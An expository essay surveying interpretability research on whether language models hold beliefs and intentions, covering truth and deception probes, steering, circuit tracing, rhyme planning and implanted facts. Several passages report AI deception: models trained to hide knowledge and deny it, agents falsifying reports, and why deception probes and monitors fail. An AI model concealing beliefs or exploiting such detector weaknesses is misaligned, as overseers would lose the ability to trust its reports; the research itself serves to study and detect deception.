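Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the probe ranks every false sentence above every true one. On the sentences about cities, the probes were nearly perfect from the fourth layer onwards.

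This difference between true and false sentences comes from the model's training, not from the probe. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four kinds of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58 when trained on a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights. All four scored 1.0 on the real model. But the scores don't show what the model learned that separates the two groups of sentences.

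### A probe without labels

Labels limit researchers to questions that somebody can already answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid using labels by relying on the fact that a clear yes-or-no question has exactly one right answer.

They turned each question, such as whether cats are mammals, into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No". They subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe couldn't simply learn to recognise the last word. The probe gave each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and training made this sum as small as possible:

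[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes inconsistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second penalizes low confidence, and without it the probe could avoid any penalty by giving 0.5 to everything. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No", the two terms add up to 0.01. If it gives 0.5 to both, they add up to 0.25, and if it gives 0.9 and 0.8, they add up to 1.13.

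Swapping true and false in all the probe's answers would leave the sum unchanged, so Burns and colleagues scored whichever version was more accurate. Averaged over five models, the probe answered 71% of questions correctly, compared with 67% for the models' own answers and 84% for a probe trained with labels. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the one being tested. Most of the models weren't misled, but the accuracy of one fell from 80% to 71%, while the probe's accuracy on that model stayed above 80%. This was their best evidence that a probe could find what a model knew when its answers were wrong.

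However, other properties besides truth also belong to exactly one of two opposite answers. If most people believe that cats are mammals, they don't also believe that cats aren't, so a detector of popular belief would do well on both terms. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also points out that once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and his colleagues inserted the opinions of an invented character, Alice, into the texts and found that the method could pick out Alice's opinion instead of the right answer.

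### Negations and harder questions

Azaria and Mitchell, who wrote in 2023 that a model "knows when it's lying", did train their probes on labeled sentences, and the probes were very accurate. But Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann noticed that none of the sentences contained a negation. When they added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they had trained the probes on other negated sentences (Herrmann and Levinstein 2025, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*).

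Poulis and colleagues have since found a likely reason for failures of this kind. When they trained a probe on affirmative sentences about cities, using layers 4 to 10, it got negated sentences almost exactly backwards. A probe that detected whether the city and the country belong together would make this mistake. It would label "Paris is not in France" as true because Paris and France match. From the middle layers on, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of sentence.

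Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had more success in 2023. They found truth directions that worked across different subjects, and they could change whether a model treated a sentence as true or false by altering its activations. But the directions for plain and negated sentences about cities seemed to differ. One explanation they considered was that the model has no single feature for truth and instead represents the truth of different kinds of statement separately.

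Bao and colleagues think that the earlier failures were due more to the models than to the probes. They trained probes on plain sentences about six subjects and tested them on the negated versions in eight models of increasing ability. The probes failed on all six subjects in the weakest models, Llama 2 7B and its chatbot version, and succeeded on all six in the strongest, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers counted any result above chance as a success, which is a low bar, but the trend is clear. Probes trained only on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on answers to general-knowledge questions.

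A probe trained on one task may do much worse on a related one when the model has to work something out. Poulis and colleagues tested whether probes could tell if exactly two cities in a list of five were in Germany. A probe trained on this task scored 0.82, so the activations carried a good deal of information about the answer, but a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57. In arithmetic, probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two or three. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a fact also made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one in some layers.

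These results come from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so larger models may do better. The labels also record whether a sentence is true, not whether the model believes it. If the model miscounts the German cities, the researchers will score a correct reading of its belief as an error. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, so we can't tell how often this happened.

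### A perfect detector of popular belief

Suppose researchers test a truth probe on 1,000 sentences, and popular belief is right about 970 of them. The other 30 are myths that most people believe, such as "People use only a tenth of their brains", and facts that most people don't believe, such as "A day on Venus lasts longer than its year".

| Kind of sentence | Number | Label for truth | Label for popular belief |
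|---|---|---|---|
| True and widely believed | 485 | Yes | Yes |
| False and not widely believed | 485 | No | No |
| False but widely believed | 20 | No | Yes |
| True but not widely believed | 10 | Yes | No |

A perfect detector of popular belief would match the truth labels on the first 970 sentences and score 97%. A real truth detector that made random mistakes on 4% of the sentences would score 96%. Testing on more sentences of the same kind wouldn't help, because about 3% of those would be myths or surprising facts too. To tell the two detectors apart, the researchers would have to test the probe on only the 30 myths and surprising facts, where a perfect detector of popular belief scores 0% and a perfect truth detector scores 100%.

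Suppose somebody relabels the 30 sentences according to popular belief. The activations stay the same, but the detector that scored 97% now scores 100%, and the perfect truth detector drops to 97%. Nothing in the activations shows which set of labels to use. The labels supply the standard of correctness, as arithmetic does for the pupil who adds seven and five, and the researchers chose the original labels because they wanted to detect truth.

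Researchers can use myths to separate truth from popular belief, but not from expert opinion, because experts know that the myths are false. To separate truth from expert opinion, they would need sentences that experts get wrong, and nobody would know how to label those. Herrmann and Levinstein recognise this limit. Researchers need to base their labels on settled facts, which are also the facts that scientists accept and that anyone can check online.

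A lie detector needs to identify what the model believes, which may differ from both the truth and expert opinion. Researchers, including Cooney and colleagues, usually handle this by keeping only questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to lie. But this removes every case in which the model is sincerely wrong, and those are the cases that could show whether the detector was tracking the model's beliefs or the facts.

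In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built sets of examples that separate truth from other properties, as the 30 sentences separate it from popular belief. In one set, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The right answer appears in round brackets, which breaks the instruction, and a wrong answer appears in square ones. A probe that has learned to detect obedience will therefore score the wrong answer higher. In another set, false answers are more likely than true ones as a continuation of the text, and in a third, the model plays a character who privately believes something false.

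The researchers tested eight probes from earlier work on Llama 3.3 70B, and each failed at least one of these tests. On the brackets, all but one ranked wrong answers above right ones, and that one scored 0 on the character's private beliefs, which means it had them backwards. The researchers then trained a new probe on data that included questions with instructions to answer wrongly, so that the true answer was not always the one the instructions called for. It scored 1.0 on all three tests. This is progress, but they had designed the training data to remove these confusions, and they expect others remain. On a newer model, one of the earlier probes scored almost perfectly on all three tests but failed when the model played a role.

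### What models represent as true while playing a role

A language model can say that the Earth orbits the Sun and then deny it when playing Aristotle. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used a truth probe to test whether role-playing changes anything besides the model's words. They had models play 15 historical figures, including Darwin. For each figure, they wrote falsehoods that the person would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, and falsehoods on the same topics that the person would have rejected. They scaled the probe so that ordinary false sentences scored 0 on average and ordinary true ones scored 1.

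Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character made it play the part very convincingly, but raised the score of the period's false beliefs by only 0.05. This small change matched the model's behaviour. When the researchers made it assert one of these beliefs and then told it that many experts disagreed, it stood by the belief 14% of the time, and it often backed down without dropping the character.

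More thorough training, which used a written description of the character's outlook, raised the score by 0.12, and the model then defended 62% of the beliefs. The biggest change came in a model that had not been trained to play a character. After training on examples of bad medical advice, it had begun to give malicious answers on other subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Its scores for falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28. It defended 56% of the false claims the researchers gave it and reasoned from 82% of them.

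The probe distinguishes ways of changing a model that might look alike in a short conversation, and its results broadly match how firmly each model maintains its claims. It also had some success with single statements. The model playing a character defended about 7% of statements with low probe scores and 27% of those with high scores.

But the period's false beliefs scored 0.43 after the ordinary training, so they must have scored nearly 0.4 before it, when the model wasn't playing a role. A modern model presumably doesn't half believe in the aether. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may be tracking how coherent or likely a sentence is. Many nineteenth-century writers described the aether as a fact, which would make sentences asserting its existence more likely than arbitrary falsehoods.

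In that study the statements appeared in the user's part of the conversation, so the probe measured how the model processed a claim it read. Von Klinski and colleagues used claims the models themselves produced while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the earlier probes seemed to work, scoring between 0.86 and 0.94. But all the false answers followed an instruction to play a character, and all the true ones followed an instruction to be a helpful assistant, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When the researchers put both true and false answers after the same instruction to play the character, one probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another from 0.86 to 0.44. Their own probe scored 0.98 in both tests.

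That probe can apparently detect what the model would say as an ordinary assistant even while it is playing a flat-earther. Whether the model's denials that the Earth is round are lies depends on how we define lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count them as lies because they contradict what the assistant would normally say and could mislead users whatever the reason for them. In the ordinary sense of the word, a model asked to play a flat-earther is more like an actor.

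### Four requirements for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements that an inner state should meet before we call it a belief. Each is a matter of degree.

The first is accuracy. The state should be correct on questions we expect the model to get right, because true beliefs should help explain why it performs so well. Researchers test this whenever they compare a probe's outputs with the labels.

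Coherence requires the state to respect logic and paraphrase. If the model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. A probe can test this even on questions nobody can answer, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, because a coherent model won't believe that it is both.

Uniformity requires the state to be readable in the same way across different subjects. Researchers can check this by training a probe on statements about cities and testing it on statements about sums. Poulis and colleagues' results suggest that small models meet this requirement for simple facts but not for answers that take several steps.

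The last requirement is that, when generating text, the model uses the state as a person would use a belief. A probe alone can't test this, so researchers need an intervention such as Marks and Tegmark's.

The detector of popular belief shows why the last requirement matters. Popular belief is 97% accurate as a guide to truth, is mostly coherent, and covers every subject that people have opinions about. If a model had an inner state that tracked popular belief, the first three requirements would give us little reason to deny that the state was the model's own belief. The model would probably use the state as well, since knowing what most people think helps predict what they will write. Herrmann and Levinstein would have to say that the model doesn't use the state in the right way, which they admit is hard to establish while nobody understands how a model as a whole arrives at its output.

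Unlike the other requirements, uniformity matters to Herrmann and Levinstein mainly because, without it, researchers wouldn't know where to look for a belief on a new subject. They accept that a model might track truth in a piecemeal way and still, in a sense, have beliefs. A person's beliefs about arithmetic and about her family might also depend on quite different brain activity, and we wouldn't conclude that she lacked either. So if a probe trained on statements about cities fails on sums, the model's beliefs are harder to read, but the failure is weak evidence that it has none.

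### Believing and accepting

People also act on things they don't believe. A barrister may doubt that her client is innocent, but she takes his innocence for granted when she plans his defence. The philosopher Michael Bratman called this attitude acceptance. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that probes can't distinguish acceptance from belief. Like belief, acceptance guides action, has to be fairly coherent, and can concern any subject, so it could pass most of Herrmann and Levinstein's tests.

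We can tell belief from acceptance by changing the circumstances. The barrister stops treating her client as innocent when she goes home, or when a friend asks whether to lend the client money. Beliefs stay much the same across settings and change with the evidence, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. A probe trained on sentences labelled "true" and "false" has had no examples of this difference, and Friedman and Duede think that even designing suitable examples would itself be a research project.

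*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a case that shows how hard it could be to tell what a model believes. The Google DeepMind researchers told the company's Gemini model that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen through most attempts to make it stop. The effect was much weaker when they told it to pretend to be Qwen. They conclude that the plain statement changed what Gemini believed about itself. But Gemini might instead have accepted the statement only for the purposes of that conversation. The researchers report that strong evidence could persuade it that it wasn't Qwen, which is how a belief should behave. However, a person who had accepted something only for the sake of a conversation might also stop once it became absurd.

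Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should study behaviour first, across many settings, and use probes to support that work. Researchers can also read a probe in each of those settings. Sturgeon and colleagues did roughly this and found that a probe's score for a false claim hardly changed when the model took on a role in which it would assert that claim. If the score tracks belief, we would expect this result from a model that accepts the claim only while playing the role, without believing it. Friedman and Duede are still right that showing this took a change of setting as well as a probe.

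### Deception probes and their labels

A deception probe works like a truth probe, but its examples are labelled "deceptive" or "honest". Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve something. Anyone who labels an example as deceptive is therefore judging what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

In practice, replies are labeled as lies by simpler rules. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a collection of examples in which a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. Such lies are told on instruction, much like those of a student in a scanner who is asked to deny having the five of clubs.

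Smith and colleagues give examples in which such rules go wrong. One widely used test casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents and has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini answered with a false assurance, which the test would label dishonest, but it also described its ramrod posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a thriller. In another test, the user asks a question about viruses, says the right answer will help build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Google's Gemma model often chose a wrong letter, then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Since a deceiver wouldn't announce this, the model seems to have been looking for a way to refuse while still giving a letter.

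A model may also say false things by reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators without any beliefs about what they think. Developers can train a model to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, and the model need not be trying to make Alice believe anything. A probe trained on such examples might detect reflexive falsehoods well but miss a model that was planning to mislead someone.

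Cooney and colleagues tried to get better labels by training 13 models to hide information that their behaviour showed they were using. One kind of model learned to treat the user as a woman but deny knowing the user's sex. When the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model used the feminine "allée", but when the user asked about their sex directly, it answered that it had no idea. The translation is behavioural evidence of belief that doesn't depend on the model's own account.

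Two kinds of activation probe typically scored 0.85 and 0.81 on models that had only been told to lie. These scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing would give 0.50. On the 13 trained models, the probes scored 0.52 and 0.65. Another AI model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, so the comparison favoured that model.

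A probe with a high overall score can also perform poorly at the low false-alarm rates that matter in practice. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 19% of cases when set to raise a false alarm on 1% of neutral steps. An earlier deception probe from Apollo Research seemed to catch at least 96% of cases with 1% false alarms, but the figure fell to 73% after Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in how the software set the threshold.

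In *AgentDecept*, the researchers ran transcripts of Gemini's work through a different model and applied the probe to that model's activations, not to those of the agents that had falsified the reports. The probe may be useful for finding suspicious transcripts, but it measures how one model processes an account of what another did, so it can't show what Gemini intended.

Even with perfect labels, there might be nothing for a probe to detect. Smith and colleagues compare deception to the discovered attack in chess, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack. A program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks without any internal state that represents them, because its search picks each one as the best move. If a model deceived people in that way, a probe's failure to detect deception would not be evidence of honesty.

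### Turning activations into sentences

A researcher using a probe has to decide beforehand what to look for. Some newer tools instead use a second language model to describe activations in ordinary words. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and his colleagues published one called an "activation oracle". They feed the studied model's activations into the second model, in place of some of the words it would normally read, and ask it a question about the activations. They trained the second model on many examples for which they already knew the answer.

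A language model writes coherent sentences whatever input it is given, so the coherence of its description is no evidence that the description is right. Researchers have to check it against something they know independently. The result may look similar to the decoded V-waves in Putnam's story, but those were convincing because they were coherent.

Researchers also have to find out how the second model reached its answer. Activations usually carry a lot of information about the text that produced them. If the text is a suspicious email, the second model might reconstruct enough of it to guess that the writer is lying, as any reader could. A better test uses facts that the first model learned in training and that don't appear in the text. Karvonen's team reported some success with such tests, but a 2026 post by Neel Nanda and two other researchers is titled "Current activation oracles are hard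 to use".

Words such as "believes" and "intends" raise the same problem here as in the labels for a deception probe. The second model learned from training examples when to write "The model intends to deceive the user". If those examples didn't distinguish deceiving from playing a part, its sentences won't either, even if they sound precise.

### How neurons and features get their names

Other researchers start with a single neuron, a small unit of the network that computes one number. They collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what those texts have in common. If nearly all the texts mention bridges, the researchers might call it a bridge neuron. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write such descriptions for all roughly 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2. They tested each description by using it to predict how active the neuron would be on other texts. Only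 about a thousand of the descriptions gave accurate predictions.

The name researchers give a neuron can also depend on which texts they examine. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and his colleagues found that a neuron could seem to stand for one simple idea in one collection of texts and a different one in another. A name based only on a neuron's strongest responses can mislead because it leaves out the weaker ones. For example, a neuron that is most active for the Golden Gate Bridge may respond more weakly to San Francisco, red paint and suspension cables.

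Many neurons also seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers began to look for features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons. They often find them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding a few patterns from a very large set. They name these patterns much as they name neurons.

The number of things a neuron or feature responds to also depends partly on who is naming them. If a neuron is active for bridges, tunnels and ferries, one person may count three things, while another who thinks of "ways of crossing water" may count one.

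Even a perfectly accurate name for a neuron identifies only what the neuron represents, not the model's attitude toward it. Suppose a neuron is active when, and only when, deception is involved. It might be active when the model reads a spy novel, warns a pensioner about a fraudulent email, or lies to its user. Someone who saw only that the "deception neuron" was active couldn't tell which of these the model was doing.

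## Evidence from changing a language model's internal states

A researcher may find a "deception neuron" that is active both when a model lies and when it reads a spy novel. She can observe the neuron on more texts, but she can also test whether it affects lying by raising or lowering its activity and seeing whether the model lies more or less often.

If changing some of a model's activations changes its answer, those activations contribute to the answer. A correlation is weaker evidence, because a probe may pick up something that accompanies the answer without contributing to it. Similarly, a barometer reliably falls before a storm, but pushing its needle can't start one, because low air pressure causes both the reading and the storm.

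Researchers usually want to conclude more than this. They reason that if changing an inner state changes a model's behaviour as a change of belief or plan would, then the state has the content of that belief or plan. The behaviour has to change in the particular way that content would lead us to expect. Missing her morning coffee may make a chess player play worse, for example, even though coffee isn't about chess.

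### Steering, patching and circuit tracing

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used it to change the rhymes in couplets. To turn a rhyme for "sick" into a rhyme for "pain", for example, they gave a model 85 lines of each kind and averaged its activations at the end of the lines. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages, slightly enlarged:

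s = 1.5 × (average for "pain" lines − average for "sick" lines)

They then gave the model a new line that rhymed with "sick" and added 1.5 times s to its activations at a single token. They used 1.5 because a slightly larger vector had a more consistent effect. If the method worked, the next line would rhyme with "pain".

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe how Anthropic researchers held a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum. When someone asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz correctly conclude that the model uses this feature to produce its output. But the model also steered conversations about everything else back to the bridge. A person who believed they were a bridge could presumably still discuss other subjects,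 so the researchers don't seem to have created a belief. At a level so far above its normal maximum, the feature may also have effects that it doesn't normally have.

Patching avoids such extremes. A researcher runs the model on two inputs and copies the activations from one place in one run into the same place in the other. The model itself produced the copied activations, although it might never have produced the resulting combination.

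Circuit tracing is more ambitious because it aims to show the steps by which a model reaches an answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a simpler stand-in for the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. The stand-in has up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model, but only about a hundred are active at any token, so people can inspect and name them. The researchers then draw a graph showing how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.

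This replacement model picked the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, a set that excluded the easiest ones. To study a single prompt, the researchers add corrections that make the two models' outputs match exactly. They point out that the two models may still compute those outputs differently. For instance, a replacement limited to a few active features may turn a two-step calculation into a pair of one-step shortcuts. So the researchers suppress or strengthen the graph's features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph's predictions. They generally do, with some exceptions. The graph also doesn't show why the model attends to some earlier words and not others.

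In a companion study, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by going from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the features for Dallas, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for "capital", it gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". Turning up the bridge feature put the bridge into every answer, but each of these changes altered the part of the answer it should have. This result supports the label "Texas" far better than a correlation could.

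### Mine or yours

In the board game Othello, one player places black discs and the other places white, and each captures the other's discs by trapping them between two of their own. In 2022 Kenneth Li and his colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to predict a legal next move almost every time, and the researchers wanted to know whether it kept track of the discs.

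The researchers' simple probes, which took a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong about the contents of roughly a fifth of the squares. A more flexible probe was wrong about fewer than 2%. The researchers then altered the activations until the flexible probe's output for a chosen disc changed to the opposite colour, and checked the model's predicted moves. These differed on average from the legal moves on the altered board by 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left alone. The method worked just as well for board arrangements that could never occur in a legal game, which the model couldn't have memorised.

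In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found out why the simple probes had failed. The discs had been labelled "black" and "white", but the model predicts both players' moves in turn, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. When they relabelled the discs "mine" and "yours", simple probes were more than 99% accurate in the later layers. A disc that stays black is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's, so no fixed weighted sum could pick out its colour. The flexible probe had apparently computed the colour from whose disc it was and whose turn it was.

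Friedman and Duede take this as a warning that researchers may project their own concepts onto a model. In this case, the researchers also discovered that they had done so. The new labels allowed a much simpler probe to succeed, so they were more than another way to describe the same result.

But the first team's interventions had also worked, even though they used the less natural labels. On any given turn, all the black discs belong to one player, so changing a disc from black to white also changes it from "mine" to "yours" or the reverse. Researchers therefore can't determine which label the model uses by experimenting on a single turn. They could test this by copying the model's internal state for a square with a black disc from Black's turn into White's. If the state represents "black", the model should still treat the disc as Black's, but if it represents "mine", the model should now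 treat the disc as White's.

Under either label, it is still unclear whether the model represents a board at all. It might be tracking 60 symbols whose relations happen to have the same structure as an Othello board, much as the wood of a slide rule works equally well for adding or multiplying.

### A rhyme in advance

Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Their graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A language model writes one token at a time, so the researchers had expected it to start the line and look for a rhyme when it got to the end.

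When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This changed the middle of the line as well as the end, removing the comparison that led up to "rabbit". The researchers also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

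Maar and colleagues object that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a model whose weights only Anthropic has, so nobody else can reproduce it. They steered 23 models that anyone can download, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. By steering at the end of the first line, they could change the rhyme in nearly all of the models. Gemma 2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when they steered it towards rhymes for "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They conclude that even small models plan.

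The change of rhyme alone doesn't show that the model planned ahead. Suppose someone secretly changes the last word of a poet's first line, and her second line rhymes with the new word. She may have planned the rhyme from the start, or she may have looked back at the first line only when she needed a rhyme. Steering at the last word might similarly change the information the model retrieves later, when it produces the rhyme.

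Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated these possibilities by testing the last word of a line and the line break that follows it. In the largest models of three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. But when Ma and Rui patched the line break with activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B often switched to that rhyme, doing so 63% of the time at the best layer. That figure comes from just five pairs of prompts, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, patching at the line break had almost no effect, while patching at the last word worked at every layer. Their output apparently depended on the information at the last word, not the line break. Probes alone would not have revealed this difference from Gemma.

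Ma and Rui traced the transfer of the rhyme in Gemma to five attention heads, which move information between tokens. Patching only the route through these heads had 90% as much effect as replacing everything at the line break.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count an internal state as a plan only if it causes the model to write a particular later word and also makes it write words that lead up to that one. Their simplest test uses the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an" if it is going to say "accountant". The smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a", while the one with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Suppressing its "accountant" features made "an" less likely, and in cases where models had got the article wrong, multiplying these features by five made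 "an" more likely. The features for a word the model hasn't yet written therefore affect the word before it, as the definition requires.

The same models did less well on couplets. Hanna and Ameisen could steer the larger ones to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, and the middle of the line often changed too. But those changes didn't help the models reach the new rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word and steered the models towards that rhyme again, the models reached it no more often from the altered lines than from the original ones.

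Maar and colleagues found signs of such preparation in every model. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and the models supplied a word with the right rhyme more often than chance. This test is easy to pass, because a second line about birds may well end in "wing" or "sing" whether or not the rhyme was planned. Hanna and Ameisen's larger models also showed slight signs of preparation, so the two teams may differ mainly in how much preparation they count as planning. Both teams studied fairly small models, and models larger than these may plan further ahead.

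In these experiments, a state at the end of the first line might describe that line as ending in an "-ight" sound, or it might direct the model to end the next line with one. Changing the state would change the rhyme in either case, so only the second line's earlier words can show whether the model was working towards the rhyme.

### Planted answers and planted facts

Some researchers use "belief" for any inner state that guides an answer. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) told models that the capital of France is New York, then asked them for the capital. They treated a model's representations of Paris and New York as competing beliefs. They measured the strength of each by copying activations into a fresh run of the model, in place of the x in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and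 checking which city the model described. Across their tasks and models, amplifying a chosen answer in the activations made the model give that answer in 67% to 85% of cases.

The measure responds to more than the mention of a city. In Gemma-3-27B, with no false claim in the prompt, Paris led New York by 0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1. Adding "New York is a city" reduced this lead to 0.34, while adding the false claim about the capital put New York ahead by 0.35. But New York's lead was largest, at 0.49, when the researchers told the model to treat the user's word as authoritative. A model that was going along with the user without believing the claim would score like this. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept that a belief, as they define it, guides the model's answer but is not necessarily what the model holds to be true.

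In 2025 Stewart Slocum and his colleagues set a higher standard in a study of false facts implanted in models. They asked whether a model used the new fact in reasoning about related matters, whether it kept to the fact when challenged or when examining its own answer, and whether a truth probe classed the fact with things the model really knew. For example, a model that believes an implanted claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance should get different answers about the orbits of planets, not simply recite the new law.

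The researchers compared three ways to implant a fact in a model. Stating the fact in the prompt didn't produce anything that behaved like a deep belief, and neither did editing the weights that seemed to store the old fact. Training the model on many invented documents that treated the new fact as true often produced such a belief. But this method worked poorly for facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world. Those implanted facts were easy to dislodge, and probes could distinguish them from the model's genuine knowledge.

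The most precise intervention was one of the least successful. An edit that changes the answer to one question alters something that helps cause that answer, but not everything that would have to change for the model to believe something else. There may be no single place where an edit could change the belief.

### Whether a planned rhyme is an intention

The philosopher Iwan Williams, who led the work on *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, has compared the inner states of language models with human intentions. In an interview, AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*, he explains five marks of intention and says the last two rely heavily on Michael Bratman's work. He applies the marks to two kinds of inner state.

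Researchers can change two kinds of internal state: output features, such as the feature for "rabbit", and function vectors, which represent tasks. For example, given the prompt "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a model will continue with "down", even without an instruction to give opposites. Researchers can take the average output of each attention head that matters most for this task and add these averages together. Adding the resulting vector to the activations on another prompt makes the model give opposites there too.

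| Mark of intention | Human example | Williams's verdict, as Friedman and Duede report it |
|---|---|---|
| It directs action | Someone who intends to put beer in the fridge changes what is in the fridge | Both kinds of state plausibly do this |
| It can have a distant aim | Planning to retire at 65 | Both can concern tokens at least ten places ahead |
| It can be abstract | Intending to get a well-paid job, without having one in mind | Both can be abstract |
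| It commits the person | Agreeing to meet a friend for lunch settles the matter unless something comes up | Doubtful |
| It plays a part in planning | Intending to go on holiday leads to buying tickets and rules out other trips | Partial, because the states constrain one another only loosely |

According to the abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, the result is mixed. Ten tokens is a short span, but it is long enough to show that the state isn't simply a tendency to produce the next word.

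Commitment is the hardest of the five conditions for a model to satisfy. Someone who wants both cake and a smaller waist has conflicting desires, and intending to eat the cake settles the conflict. In the carrot poem, "rabbit" and "habit" were both active before the line began. On Williams's view, the model hasn't committed itself as a person does if a word it isn't going to use continues to influence the line.

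Friedman and Duede answer that people who have made up their minds also keep alternatives open. A hiker who intends to climb a mountain may choose the path that passes a pub, in case it rains. Her fallback plan affects how she carries out her main plan, but she still intends to climb the mountain. The second word might have the same role in the model as the fallback plan has for the hiker.

The influence of a rejected alternative doesn't rule out an intention. But a hiker who hasn't decided between the mountain and the pub might take the same path as one who has decided on the mountain. To tell them apart, we would have to see what each does when the weather stays fine, and how much it takes to change her mind. The Anthropic team has some evidence about this, since steering the planned words had an effect only at the line break and none later in the line. Perhaps the model had already settled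 on a word by the time of the later steering, which would be a sign of commitment. Or perhaps these features have no effect at the later tokens, where they are not normally active, in which case the result would not be a sign of commitment.

### Asking a model about a planted state

Researchers cannot rely on a model's self-reports alone to learn what it believes or intends, because it has read a vast number of human descriptions of thinking and can produce a plausible one whatever is going on inside it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a way to test such reports. Anthropic researchers planted a concept in a model's activations, so they knew what a correct report would be, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

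In one run, researchers planted a concept in Claude Opus 4.1 using the difference between its internal states for text in capital letters and for ordinary text. The model replied that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting. It had not yet written anything else about loudness, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own words. At the best layer and strength, it detected and named the planted concept about 20% of the time. In 100 runs with nothing planted, it never reported one. It failed to detect the concept when the strength was too low and started to ramble when it was too high.

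A model that is right one time in five hardly seems to have mastered the task, and Wittgenstein's teacher would not yet say that it had. But because the model produced no false alarms, its positive reports were much more trustworthy than its silence. When a report named the concept, the concept was present and had caused the report. This is a good part of what we want from someone who knows something about their own mind. The reports also often included details about how the thought felt, which nobody could check, so the same trust doesn't extend to everything in them.

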